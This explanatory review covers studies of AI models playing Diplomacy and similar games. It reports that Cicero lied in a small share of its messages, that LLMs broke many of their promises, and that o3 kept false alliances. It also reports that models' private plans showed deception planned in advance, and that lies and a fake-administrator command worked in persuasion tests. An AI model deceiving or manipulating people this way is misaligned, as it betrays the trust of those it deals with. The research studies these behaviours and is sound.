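People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although Cicero seemed to break fewer commitments. Their suspicions of each other were mostly wrong, since only five of the 162 messages they took for lies were lies. People also reported lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages, compared with 2% of those to other people. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) offers players some help by comparing the moves that someone proposes with the moves that Cicero predicts, and treating a mismatch as a possible sign of deception.

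The low rate of broken commitments somewhat supports the designers. But only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed almost a third of the real ones. It also looked for specific moves in the same turn, where Cicero's design ties words most closely to actions. It could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, so the results don't contradict Park and colleagues' examples.

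To separate the effect of communication from that of strategy, Wongkamjan and colleagues had seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The best form of communication, which allowed only messages about moves, added 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9).

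Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies more on strategy than on communication. The low success rate of its suggestions and the large number of supply centres it won both support this. The games between copies of Cicero are weaker evidence about play with people, because human players might gang up on a neighbour who sends nonsense, and the researchers never tested Cicero without messages against people. Cicero may have needed competent conversation to avoid becoming a target, even if it rarely persuaded anyone.

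### General language models at the board

By 2025, language models could play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and three rounds of negotiation per turn. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, an open model. The score combined how long a model survived, how many supply centres it held and how early it won. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, just ahead of Kimi K2 at 40.6, and the small Gemma 3 came last at 29.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

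Other players stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but were less friendly to Kimi, the other leader. Without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi grew from 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant, to 3.1. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations had made o3 reluctant to attack its allies, which would mean that negotiation had held it back. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also runs its Diplomacy tests with and without negotiation, so it can measure such effects in other models.

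Duffy and colleagues then measured how often four models broke their promises, over eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another checked them against the next set of orders:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Not to interfere | 10% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| To join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
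| To support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35% of its promises and Kimi broke 51%. Kimi promised more joint attacks, but this explains little of the difference. With the same mix of promises as Gemini, Kimi would still have broken about 48%.

All four models broke promises to attack or give support much more often than promises to leave others alone. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that models understand the strategic downsides of their promises. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of peace by doing nothing, whereas support requires a precise order. Models in these tests often got such orders wrong, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders from the models in the main comparison. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. The differences in the first two rows are better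 evidence about loyalty, although they come from few games and GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent.

These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all its messages, including those that promised nothing.

In another test, the researchers put Turkey in a position where every other power considered it an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Mistral Small played all the other powers. An attempt counted as a success if the recipient stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, whether or not it changed its orders. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Overall, lying succeeded 11% of the time, and a command from a fake administrator 31%.

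The technology newsletter Every ran dozens of games between leading models of 2025 to see whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in competition. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* reports that OpenAI's o3 maintained false alliances for long periods, Anthropic's Claude preferred peace, and DeepSeek's R1 made threats. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that models given the same rules can negotiate in very different ways.

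*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that break their word were already planning to when they gave it. Three leading models played six games simpler than Diplomacy, each lasting ten rounds. In every round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model's action didn't match its announcement, the private plan usually showed that the model had already intended this. Where deception was most common, this was true in more than 90% of cases. Cicero was designed not to make promises it already planned to break, but it could still change its plan afterwards.

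The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, a gap in their payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.
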